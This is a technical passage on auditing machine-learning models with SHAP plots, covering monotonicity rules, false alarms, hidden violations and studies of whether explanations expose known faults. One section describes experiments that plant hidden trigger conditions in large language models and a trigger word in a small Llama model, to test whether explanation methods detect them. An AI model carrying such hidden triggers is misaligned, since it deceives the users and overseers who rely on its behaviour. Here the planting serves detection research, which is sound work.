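Beeswarm and dependence plots show the pattern but hide the individual input and its output, which decide whether a site breaks rule A. A model can break a threshold rule even if a feature's effect has the right direction everywhere. Kumar trained a model in which deeper groundwater could never raise the output, but it still predicted spreading at a depth of 5.014 m.

Small groups can also disappear, especially in averages. Suppose shaking has a SHAP value of +0.3 at 80% of the sites in one interval and −1.0 at the rest. The binned mean is 0.24 − 0.20 = +0.04, which looks harmless. A beeswarm or dependence plot keeps the low dots visible, but only if their SHAP values are large in magnitude. In the earlier example of contributions that cancel, the rare subgroup's values were close to zero, so its dots would not stand out.

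These plots also have no dots where there are no data. Kumar's dependence plot uses test sites, so it leaves out even the four training sites that rule C covers. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) describe a related problem and suggest a remedy in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They construct a model of two features whose data form a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the output there clearly depends on it. This happens because interventional SHAP also runs the model outside the ring, where they chose outputs that cancel the effect.

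Their solution is to shuffle each column separately and explain the shuffled rows. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination shuffling could produce, the model's output does not depend on that feature at any of those combinations. Shuffling the Christchurch table would also create sites with combinations of distance and shaking that the earthquake never produced. Kumar's rules cover these combinations, so it is fair to include them in the plots.

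### Dots that prove a violation

Some dots are low enough to prove a violation of rule B by themselves. Let $q$ be the share of background rows with stronger shaking than the explained site, and let $M$ be the most that a change in shaking alone can alter the output. If the model obeys the rule, rows with weaker or equal shaking cannot make the interventional SHAP value negative, and the others can lower it by at most $M$ each. So

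$$\phi_{\text{shaking}} \ge -qM$$

For a tree ensemble, a safe value for $M$ is each tree's largest leaf value minus its smallest, summed over all trees. An auditor can draw $-qM$ as a curve across the dependence plot, and any dot below the curve proves that the model breaks the rule somewhere.

At site 170, $q$ is below 0.03 if the background data resemble the training sites. A model that obeyed the rule could produce a SHAP value of −2.05 there only if a change in shaking could alter its log-odds by at least 68. Raising a probability from 1% to 99% takes a change of only 9.2. A violation is therefore almost certain if the SHAP values are interventional. Hsiao and colleagues describe replacing unknown features with values sampled from the dataset, which is consistent with interventional SHAP values. The argument would not hold for the version of TreeExplainer that uses no background data.

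### The plots compared

The usefulness of each plot depends on the kind of rule:

| Plot | Threshold rule (A) | Monotonicity rule (B) | Compound rule (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | Shows how much the model uses the feature on average | The same; no direction | The same, for each feature separately |
| Beeswarm plot | Shows whether high values tend to lower the output, but not where the threshold lies | Shows dots on the unexpected side, but not the exact range | Cannot show which dots belong to the same site |
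| Dependence plot | Shows whether the feature has much influence beyond the threshold | Shows the suspect range and, with colour, the sites involved | Can show two conditions at once, one on the axis and one in colour |
| Binned mean | Shows the average influence beyond the threshold | Makes a fall easy to see, but can hide small groups | Mixes sites that meet the condition with sites that do not, unless the auditor filters them first |

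For rules A, C and D, filtering the table of predictions first and then using the plots to decide where else to look is quicker. No such filter exists for rule B, so the dependence plot is the best of the four starting points.

### A procedure for reading the plots

1. Plot the feature that the rule is about, whatever its rank. SHAP's beeswarm plot shows ten features by default, and the 2025 lateral spreading model has 25. Its published plot shows the top 15 and merges the rest into one row, where nobody can check the direction of a single feature.
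2. Mark what the rule requires before looking at the dots. For rule B this is an upward arrow, and for rule A a vertical line at 5 m. It is easy to find a physical explanation for almost any pattern after seeing it.
3. Colour the dots by a feature that is correlated with the ruled one, as Hsiao and colleagues did with elevation. SHAP's software can choose the colour itself, but it looks for the strongest interaction, which may involve a different feature. It is worth trying several.
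4. Mark where data are thin. SHAP's scatter plot draws a grey histogram along the bottom, and transparent dots also make sparse areas easier to see. The same software can trim the axis to the 1st and 99th percentiles to hide outliers. An auditor should leave this off, because trimming shaking in this way would hide about 70 of the most weakly shaken Christchurch sites, possibly including all four that rule C covers.
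5. Write down each suspect range, together with the kind of site involved, and test it on the model directly.

For the 2024 model, the list would look like this:

| Shaking | Sites | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Around 0.37 g | All | Whether the output falls when shaking rises from this level |
| 0.43 to 0.50 g | Elevation above 4 m | Whether the output falls as shaking passes 0.47 g |
| Above 0.52 g | All | Whether the output is lower than at weaker shaking for the same site |

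For Kumar's model, the range to test is 0.42 to 0.52 g. The plot does not show which sites are responsible, so the auditor should vary shaking at sites with many combinations of groundwater, distance and slope.

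## When a dependence plot raises a false alarm or hides a violation

An auditor checking rule B cannot safely read a rising dependence plot as a pass or a falling one as a violation. The plot can fall when the model obeys the rule, and every band of dots can rise when the model breaks it. Both errors occur because what the plot displays differs from what Shapley values guarantee about a single input.

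### What a monotone model guarantees

Suppose a model's output never falls when feature $i$ rises and the other features stay fixed. Then the interventional SHAP value of $i$ never falls under the same change either. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property demand monotonicity. The name comes from cost sharing in economics, where a player who demands more should not be charged less.

The proof takes a few lines, and Chen gives it for a single background row $z$. Against that row, the SHAP value of feature $i$ at input $x$ is

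$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S} w_S \bigl[f(x_i,\, x_S,\, z_{\text{rest}}) - f(z_i,\, x_S,\, z_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

where $w_S$ is the Shapley weight of the set $S$, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ holds the row's values for all features other than $i$ and those in $S$. Now raise $x_i$ by some $c > 0$ and call the new input $x'$. The second term in each bracket does not contain $x_i$, so it cancels when we subtract:

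$$\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x) = \sum_{S} w_S \bigl[f(x_i + c,\, x_S,\, z_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_i,\, x_S,\, z_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \ge 0$$

Each bracket compares two inputs that differ only in feature $i$, so no bracket is negative in a monotone model, and the weights are positive. With many background rows, the SHAP value is the average of the values for each row, so it cannot fall because none of those values falls.

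Conditional SHAP has no such guarantee, because raising $x_i$ also changes which cases the unknown features are drawn from. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely cases, $(x, y) = (1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. With $x = 1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value of $y$ drops from 16.1 to −7.9. It drops because $x$ is always 1 when $y = 0$ but only half the time when $y = 1$, and the coefficient of $x$ is 100 times that of $y$.

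The guarantee for interventional SHAP has two limits. First, it compares a site with a copy of itself in which one feature is increased, whereas two dots in a dependence plot usually represent sites that differ in several features. Second, although a monotone model's SHAP values never fall between a site and its copy, the same can be true of a model that is not monotone.

### A falling plot from a model that obeys the rule

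Consider a model with two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 < 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the data, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The rule is that the output must not fall when $x_1$ rises. The model satisfies the rule everywhere, because with $x_2$ fixed the output either rises with $x_1$ or stays at zero.

With two features, the SHAP value is again the average of two differences, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write out for a single reference row. The average output over the data is $0.75^2/2 = 0.281$, and the average of $x_1$ is 0.5. On either side of the threshold, the differences are:

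| | Just below 0.75 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ known first | 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.281 = 0.281 | 0.281 |
| $x_1$ known after $x_2$ | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | 0.266 | 0.141 |

The plotted value therefore rises from −0.391 at $x_1 = 0$ to 0.266, drops to 0.141 at the threshold, and rises again to 0.234 at $x_1 = 1$. An auditor would be wrong to read the drop as a violation. It occurs because $x_2$ changes at 0.75 and switches off the effect of $x_1$, so half of the SHAP value's calculation goes to zero.

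The plot also lacks the vertical spread that is usually a warning sign. The dots form a clean line because two inputs with the same $x_1$ also have the same $x_2$. Colouring them by $x_2$ therefore only repeats the information on the horizontal axis.

The partial dependence plot shows no violation. When $x_1$ is set to the same value in every row, the average output is $0.75x_1$, which increases over the whole range of $x_1$.

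A false alarm of this kind requires both an interaction and dependence between features. If the features are independent, sites at one level of $x_1$ have the same mix of other values as sites at the next level. By demand monotonicity, the SHAP value of $x_1$ cannot fall as $x_1$ rises with those other values held fixed, so its average cannot fall either, apart from sampling noise. If there are no interactions, the SHAP value of $x_1$ depends only on $x_1$, so dependence between features cannot cause this false alarm.

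Both conditions could hold in the Christchurch data. The downward trend that Hsiao and colleagues found on high ground could therefore in principle be a false alarm, since distance and groundwater may also change along that trend. The very low value at site 170 is still strong evidence of a violation, because that evidence does not depend on the neighbouring dots.

Curves drawn without SHAP can mislead in the same way. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) describes models made of one-feature curves and two-feature interactions, fitted so that the whole model is monotone, but warns that a feature's own curve may not be, especially when features depend on each other. Even in a simulation with independent features, the fitted curves had small dips caused by numerical approximation. A dip in one curve of an EBM with interactions is therefore a reason to investigate, but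 doesn't prove that the whole model violates monotonicity.

### A rising plot from a model that breaks the rule

The opposite error is worse for an auditor, because nothing prompts a second look. Take the earlier example of contributions that cancel and make the reversal in the rare subgroup half as steep:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 = 0 \\ -0.5\,x_1 & \text{if } x_2 = 1 \end{cases}$$

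As before, $x_1$ is uniform between −1 and 1, $x_2$ is independent of it and equals 1 in 5% of cases, and the rule is that the output must not fall when $x_1$ rises. The model breaks this rule throughout the group where $x_2 = 1$.

If $x_1$ becomes known first, the expected output changes by $0.95x_1 - 0.05 \times 0.5x_1 = 0.925x_1$. In the small group, if $x_1$ becomes known after $x_2$, the change is $-0.5x_1$. The SHAP value is the average of the two, $0.2125x_1$. The slopes against $x_1$ in both groups are:

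| Slope against $x_1$ | Large group ($x_2 = 0$) | Small group ($x_2 = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | +0.9625 | +0.2125 |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | +0.0375 | −0.7125 |
| Output | +1 | −0.5 |

The dependence plot for $x_1$ shows two straight, rising bands. Colouring the dots by $x_2$ separates the bands but doesn't make the plot clearer, since the flatter band looks like a group in which $x_1$ has a weaker effect in the expected direction. The binned mean and the partial dependence plot both rise with a slope of 0.925.

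The features are independent in this example, so correlation does not explain the result. The SHAP value averages the feature's effect in the small subgroup with its effect in the whole population. In general, if the population average has slope $m$ and the subgroup has slope $-b$, the SHAP value in the subgroup has slope $(m - b)/2$. The SHAP value therefore rises whenever the output falls less steeply in the subgroup than it rises on average.

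Subgroups defined by several conditions can hide steeper falls. Suppose the output has a slope of +1 except where three rare conditions, each on a different feature, hold together. The slope there is −2. The feature under audit comes after all three of those features in only a quarter of the orders. In the other orders, its expected effect still has a slope close to +1. The SHAP value in the subgroup therefore has a slope of about $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 2 = +0.25$, even though the output's slope there is −2.

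### Where the trace remains

If the output falls while the SHAP value of $x_1$ rises, local accuracy requires the SHAP value of some other feature to fall. In the example, that feature is $x_2$.

The dependence plot for $x_2$ has two columns of dots. At $x_2 = 0$, the SHAP values lie between −0.0375 and +0.0375, so the dots look like a single point. At $x_2 = 1$, they lie between −0.7125 and +0.7125, a range 19 times as wide. Both columns average zero, so a binned mean hides this difference. If the auditor colours the dots by $x_1$, the second column runs from red (high $x_1$) at the bottom to blue (low $x_1$) at the top, so high values of $x_1$ go with low SHAP values for $x_2$.

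A wide column alone is weak evidence of a violation, because a harmless interaction can also produce one. To recover what the model does in the small group, the auditor has to add the slopes, $0.2125 - 0.7125 = -0.5$. This is easy with two features, but with 25 the compensating fall may be spread over several plots, and it is simpler to look at the model's output.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates the two effects that the SHAP value averages here. The standalone effect is the average change in output when a feature's value is copied from the explained input into background rows. The in-context effect is the output at the explained input minus the average output when background values replace that feature alone. In the small group, these effects are $0.925x_1$ and $-0.5x_1$. If the two effects have opposite signs and both exceed a threshold in magnitude,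 Oh labels the feature "reversed". With the default threshold, a tenth of the output's standard deviation, about 89% of the small group would get this label. In the false-alarm model, $x_1$ would instead be "gated" wherever $x_2$ is at least 0.75, because the context switches its effect off without reversing it.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks fitted to functions with known behaviour. For the reversed cases, the function was $2x_1 - 3x_1x_2$, with $x_2$ above 0.8. The method recognised all of them, while a variant that used the ordinary SHAP value instead of the in-context effect recognised only 40%. The averaging described above probably explains most of the difference. At $x_2 = 0.9$, the output has a slope of −0.7 in $x_1$, but the slope of an interventional SHAP value is only −0.1, which is easy to mistake for no effect.

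Such cases may not be rare in practice. On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of entries with nearly the same SHAP value and found that 45 to 57% of the pairs had different labels, though this range includes every kind of label difference, not only reversals. A reversed label doesn't prove that a monotonicity rule is broken, because two rising curves of different shapes can lie on opposite sides of their averages at a middling value of a feature.

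### The same fault in a heart-disease model

Günther and colleagues found a hidden fall in the output of a model that predicts whether a patient has heart disease. The model is a boosted ensemble of 100 trees, each with at most three levels of splits. They trained it on the UCI heart disease data, which combine patients from several hospitals. The SHAP values are interventional.

Across the dataset, SHAP values for age rise with age. From the plot, a doctor might conclude that a 43-year-old patient with a negative value would have a higher predicted risk at 53, where the plotted value is about zero. The researchers checked this kind of conclusion on one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the SHAP values for age rose with age in this group too. But when the researchers varied that one patient's age in the model and kept every other feature fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

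If cardiologists had required that predicted risk never fall with age, this one sweep would have shown that the model violates the rule. The dependence plot suggested that the model followed it, even though the plot showed only similar patients.

The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the other features, whose SHAP values can also change when age changes. They give the example of exercise-induced angina, whose SHAP value varies from 0.3 to 0.5 among the similar patients who have it, so the value must depend on something besides the angina itself. They suggest that age may be part of the reason. They did not recompute the angina value as age varied, so angina's contribution to the discrepancy remains a guess, but the predicted risk falls whether or not that guess is correct.

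### Why additive models are exempt

An additive model is a sum of one-feature curves, so every difference in Shapley's formula for a feature is the same, no matter which other features are known. The dependence plot then traces the feature's own curve, shifted up or down by a constant. If the dots fall over part of the feature's range, the output falls there too, whatever values the other features take. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that interventional SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model even when the features depend on each other. Conditional SHAP does so only if the features are independent.

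*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) shows that if the audited feature never shares a tree with another feature, its dependence plot matches both the partial dependence plot and a sweep at any site, up to a vertical shift. The rest of the model need not be additive. The result holds for both the interventional version of TreeExplainer and the version that uses no background data.

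Mayer illustrates how interactions affect SHAP dependence plots with two XGBoost models of the cost of 82,017 workers' compensation claims. In the first, each tree has a single split, so every feature is additive. In the second, trees can have two levels of splits, but a training option prevents the accident date and the worker's sex from interacting with any other feature. The dots for those two features lie exactly parallel to the partial dependence plots, while the dots for the other features scatter.

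An engineer could use the same option to keep shaking out of all interactions in a Christchurch model. The dependence plot would then show whether the model follows rule B at every shaking level that has a dot, but not between the dots. However, stronger shaking would add the same log-odds at a wet riverbank as on dry high ground, which engineers may not accept.

### Nearly additive models

Few accurate models are exactly additive, so Günther and colleagues ask how far the exemption extends. For each feature they measure how much its SHAP value still varies among inputs with the same value of that feature. If this unexplained variance averages at most $\varepsilon$ for every one of $d$ features in some region $U$, then an additive model $g$ exists with

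$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim U}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2\varepsilon$$

Each curve of $g$ gives a feature's average SHAP value at each level of that feature, and the base value is added as a constant. The error $f - g$ is the sum of $d$ deviations, one per feature. Squaring it gives $d^2$ products, each averaging at most $\varepsilon$.

For a model with four features and an unexplained variance of 0.01, meaning that the dots typically lie 0.1 from the curve, the bound allows a typical error of 0.4 in log-odds. That is larger than the fall of 0.15 in Kumar's counterexample to rule B.

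The average error can also be small when the approximation is wrong for a small group. In the hidden-violation example, both features have an unexplained variance of 0.0089, so the bound is $4 \times 0.0089 = 0.036$, and the actual error equals the bound. The additive approximation, $g = 0.925x_1$, accounts for 89% of the variance in the output, but it rises throughout the small group, where the model's output falls.

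In the false-alarm example, by contrast, the dots have no vertical spread in either plot, so the bound is zero and the additive approximation matches the model exactly on the data. The curve for $x_1$ still drops at 0.75, even though changing $x_1$ alone never lowers the model's output. The theorem only limits how far $g$ can be from $f$ on inputs that resemble the data, and varying one of two linked features creates inputs that don't.

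### Explanation cards

The same researchers propose an explanation card for SHAP, written for a doctor checking a prediction. For every feature, the card plots the SHAP values of the patient and the 50 nearest neighbours, with a smooth curve through them. It also shows each feature's range among these patients and includes plain-language instructions for reading the plot.

Two dotted lines on the plot carry most of the new information. To draw them, a program varies the feature for each patient $i$ over the range found in the group and records the output. It then shifts the resulting curve vertically so that it passes through the patient's own dot:

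$$c_i(t) = f(t,\, x_{i,\text{rest}}) - f(x_i) + \phi(x_i)$$

Here $t$ is the varied value, $x_{i,\text{rest}}$ are the patient's other features, and $\phi(x_i)$ is the patient's SHAP value for the feature in question. The upper and lower dotted lines show the highest and lowest of these curves at each $t$. If the lines enclose a narrow band around the dots, the plot roughly reflects how predictions respond to the feature. For the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the band is very wide, and the card includes an instruction to the doctor not to relate the plot to the prediction.

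A dotted line that falls proves that the model violates a monotonicity rule, because if the model obeyed the rule, none of the curves $c_i$ could fall, and neither could their maximum or minimum. This goes beyond what the researchers use the lines for. The false-alarm model passes this test. In the hidden-violation example, the upper line of a card that covers both groups over the full range falls from about 1.21 at $x_1 = -1$ to 0.49 at $x_1 = 0.45$.

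But a card describes only one neighbourhood. If the 50 patients nearest to a typical case all belong to the large group, its card will look fine and won't show how the model treats the small group. A neighbourhood can also be broad, as in one published card that covers men aged 29 to 62. Even within a neighbourhood, an individual curve can fall while both edges of the envelope rise, so an auditor should keep the individual curves as well as the envelope.

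### When to trust the plot and when to run sweeps

An auditor can trust the shape of a dependence plot if the training settings guarantee that the feature's effect is additive. Limiting every tree to a single split guarantees this, as does an option that bars the feature from interactions. A plot with no vertical spread doesn't prove that the effect is additive, because linked features can also produce one.

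In any other model, a fall in the dependence plot is a reason to run the model on changed inputs. The partial dependence plot is a quick first check, since a fall there proves that the model breaks the rule. If the partial dependence plot rises, the auditor should sweep the feature at sites on both sides of the drop in the dependence plot. In the false-alarm model, the sweep at $x_2 = 0.7$ gives a rising line and the sweep at $x_2 = 0.8$ gives a flat one, and neither breaks the rule.

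A rising dependence plot never proves that a model with interactions obeys the rule. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) demonstrates a related limitation on a standard test function. SHAP plots revealed that two features interact, but didn't clearly show that both have little effect when their values are small. The paper attributes this to SHAP values emphasising contributions to individual predictions rather than the effect of changing an input.

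*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) recommends checking monotonicity with a partial dependence plot and with sweeps for rows at different percentiles of the model's output. These checks help, but a handful of rows can easily miss a small group. Ten rows chosen without regard to $x_2$ have a 60% chance of including none from a group that makes up 5% of the data.

Sweeping every site instead takes little compute. For the 7,291 Christchurch sites, 20 levels of shaking take about 146,000 runs of the model. Thousands of overlaid curves are hard to read, and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* notes the same problem with coloured dependence plots when interactions are complex. The auditor can have the program record the largest fall in each curve and sort the sites by it. In the example with slope −0.5, the entire small group would then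 appear at the top of the list.

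## Experiments on whether explanations expose known faults

The examples so far show that a SHAP plot can miss a violation, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Some plant a fault in a model, while others generate training data from a rule they wrote and then test whether the model learned it. In both cases, they can score an explanation by whether it reveals the fault.

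A fault can escape an auditor for three reasons, so it helps to ask three questions separately:

- Do the SHAP values contain a trace of the fault? As the impossibility results showed, they sometimes contain none.
- Does the plot show the trace? A bar chart of mean absolute values, for example, cannot show that a feature moves predictions in the wrong direction.
- Does the person looking at the plot notice it?

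When Hsiao and colleagues found the fault in how their Christchurch model handled shaking, the answer to all three questions was yes. But one case can't show how often explanations expose faults.

### Triggers planted in language models

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules in five large language models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Each model explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Whenever a topic met a set condition, a program added a hidden instruction, such as to answer in several paragraphs. The explanation methods had to recover the condition from the topics and answers.

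These methods need a table of numbers, so Sovrano turned the text into scores. Before any instruction was in place, each model rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including how common, technical, controversial and positive web texts about it are. These ratings, divided by 5, are the input columns. The output columns measure the answer's length, its reading difficulty, how positive or negative it is, and how subjective it is. Three more output columns hold a language model's ratings of the answer for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

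Sovrano used three sets of instructions:

| Set | Condition on the topic's ratings | Effect on the answer | Affected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | Commonality at most 4 | One sentence, instead of several paragraphs | 3 |
| Two conditions | Commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | Several paragraphs, with a negative and subjective slant if positivity is at least 4 | 5 |
| Disconnected values | As in the second set, plus a separate condition that interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5 | As in the second set, plus convoluted language for the separate condition | 6 |

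Each pairing of a condition with an affected output counts as one trigger, which makes 14 triggers per model and 70 in total.

Sovrano first ranked the 11 properties by their SHAP values across all topics. In the one-condition set, only commonality matters, so it should rank first. It ranked first for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, second for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth for the larger Llama model and seventh for the smaller one. The smaller Llama model may not have followed the instruction well, since commonality and length were only weakly related in its answers (a distance correlation of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1). Poor instruction-following can't explain every miss, because the relation was stronger in the larger Llama model (0.46), where commonality ranked fourth, than in GPT-4o (0.32), where it ranked first.

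For triggers with two conditions, the ranking scored 0.40 out of 1 in all five models. This uniform result suggests that the score counted each feature of a trigger separately. Only one feature can rank first, so the score may understate how well SHAP did.

### How RuleSHAP builds rules

A ranking of features has no thresholds and does not show which features act together. RuleFit, an older method, produces rules. It trains boosted trees on the table and turns each path through a tree into a rule, such as "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5". It then fits a linear model with one yes-or-no column per rule and a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero.

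Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP values to guide both stages:

1. It computes SHAP values for every topic, relative to an imaginary topic with the lowest ratings on everything. SHAP needs outputs for mixtures of ratings, but nobody can write a topic to match an arbitrary mixture, so the program uses the answer for the most similar real topic. Each feature's weight is the mean of its absolute SHAP values plus their standard deviation, and the program scales the weights to add up to 1.
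2. It trains XGBoost with about one feature available at each level of a tree. Features with higher weights are more likely to be available.
3. It fits the linear model with a smaller penalty for rules that use highly weighted features.
4. It ranks the remaining rules by the size of their coefficients. RuleFit also lowers the rank of rules that apply to very few topics, which can bury a rare trigger.

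The third step solves

$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Xw \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j + \varepsilon}$$

Here $v$ is the output column, $X$ records which rules apply to which topics, $w_j$ is the coefficient of rule $j$, and $\rho_j$ is the average weight of the features in that rule. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

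Sovrano counted an exact recovery only if a rule had the right output, features and thresholds. The reported proportions correspond to these numbers of triggers for which the top-ranked rule was an exact match:

| Triggers | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Two conditions | 8 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Disconnected values | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All | 22 of 70 | 40 of 70 |

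RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit almost disappears under a more lenient measure, which Sovrano used to check whether the top rule applied to the same topics as the trigger, whatever its wording. The median correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, where 1 is perfect agreement. RuleSHAP is therefore better at finding the exact conditions, which matters when comparing them with a domain rule, but hardly better at finding the affected topics.

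### Why several conditions are harder to recover

Tree fitting adds one split at a time, based on how well it separates the outputs. Suppose the ratings from 1 to 5 are equally common and independent. The trigger for long answers, commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3, applies to 24% of topics. A split on commonality alone separates a group in which 60% of the answers are long from one in which none are. If the trigger had a third condition that half of the topics met, only 30% of the answers in the first group would be long, so the split would be harder to tell from noise. Each condition also adds a feature and a threshold that the method must get exactly right. Most of the failures had the correct output or direction but a wrong feature or threshold.

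The condition on interdisciplinarity is harder for another reason. It holds for ratings of 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4, so no single threshold separates the topics well. With a threshold between 2 and 3, for example, it holds for half of the ratings below and two-thirds of those above. A path through a tree can only describe one unbroken range of a feature, so the full condition takes three rules.

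RuleSHAP did about as well with two conditions as with one, so the number of conditions does not fully explain the results. The hardest set also includes the two-condition trigger for length. In GPT-4o, RuleSHAP's top rule for length in that set was exactly this simpler trigger, so the 12 recoveries overstate how well RuleSHAP handles disconnected values.

These tests were also easier than a real audit because Sovrano wrote the conditions using the same 11 ratings that the methods received. A real fault may depend on a property that nobody thought to rate. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, too many to check one by one. Sovrano recommends treating the rules as hypotheses and testing them on changed inputs.

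### A welfare benefit with six known conditions

An older line of work starts with the correct rule and asks whether a model has learned it. In 1993, the AI and law researcher Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
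- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have less than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient

Bench-Capon's neural networks were about 99% accurate but did not properly learn the conditions on age and distance. Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). Their data had 12 relevant features and 52 columns of noise. In the ordinary data, ineligible applicants failed about four conditions on average, so a network could reach 98.95% accuracy using only four of the six conditions.

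To test one condition at a time, the researchers generated applicants who met the other five. Only the remaining condition could then decide the outcome. The networks with one hidden layer had these accuracies:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
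| 50,000 cases, with ineligible applicants failing exactly one condition | 99.64% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A model that rejected everyone would score 57.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test, so the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases had learned almost nothing useful about either condition.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij then examined whether SHAP and LIME would reveal this. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input. For SHAP, the researchers made bar charts summarising 500 test cases.

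With 2,400 ordinary training cases, the SHAP chart revealed a problem. Sex and patient type were missing from the top 20 features, and the bar for distance was about as short as those for the noise features. With 50,000 cases, distance and patient type had long bars and the noise features had shorter ones. The chart now looked right, although the network still misjudged more than a third of the applicants in the distance test. The ten LIME explanations examined for each combination of network and training data did not contradict the SHAP charts.

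The network did use both features, as the long bars indicated, but it combined them wrongly. Living nearby should help applicants whose spouse is an in-patient and count against those whose spouse is an out-patient. A bar of average influence cannot show this reversal, so the chart missed the fault, although the SHAP values may still have contained evidence of it. A dependence plot of distance, coloured by patient type, might have revealed it. If the network had learned the condition, the patient type with the higher SHAP values should change at 50 miles.

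The bar for sex was hard to interpret for a different reason. Sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 64, so its bar would be short even for a perfect network. The researchers accepted the short bar as normal, but a network that ignored sex would produce much the same bar.

In a follow-up paper, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) applied their tests to court cases generated from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. Training sets designed around the test results improved both the models' accuracy and how well they followed the law, even with imperfect data. The approach is therefore useful beyond the invented benefit, although the court cases were still artificial.

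### Networks with known attributions

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, removed the uncertainty about what a network has learned by setting its weights by hand. They could then work out what each feature's attribution should be, by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. They compared the expected attributions with those from several methods, including two that estimate Shapley values from samples. The mean squared errors were:

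| Network's behaviour | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| All conditions must hold (AND) | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| At least one condition must hold (OR) | 0.352 | 0.010 |

KernelSHAP's larger errors are more likely to come from sampling too few subsets of the features than from its use of a linear model, because it would give exact Shapley values if it tried every subset. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the linear model. With too few samples, an estimate can miss a fault that would show in the exact SHAP values. The exact algorithm for trees avoids this problem.

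In the same study, researchers planted a trigger word in a small Llama model, which was supposed to reply with one fixed token (a word or part of a word) whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. They measured how much of the attribution fell on the trigger word, with 1 as the ideal. In the version that obeyed the trigger most reliably, Shapley value sampling scored 0.67 and KernelSHAP 0.14. Removing one part of the prompt at a time and keeping the rest scored 1.00. This method tests nearly the same thing as a sweep, which may be why it worked so well on a trigger that depends on one word. In the less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08.

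### Faults that readers overlook

Readers may miss a fault even when a plot shows it clearly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from altered census data. Five used SHAP, with plots of single predictions, overall importance and individual features. The other six used a generalized additive model, a sum of one-feature curves like a simple EBM.

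The researchers had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants identified the problem, even though the researchers asked them directly about the relationship between age and income. Only one noticed that a column listed the same kind of employer under three names. These counts combine both tools, so they are not a detection rate for SHAP. They show that experienced people can miss a planted fault even when someone points them to the right feature.

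Telling people what fault to look for might help. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 200 participants and models that classify dog breeds. Some models relied on a signal planted in the images and unrelated to the dogs. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

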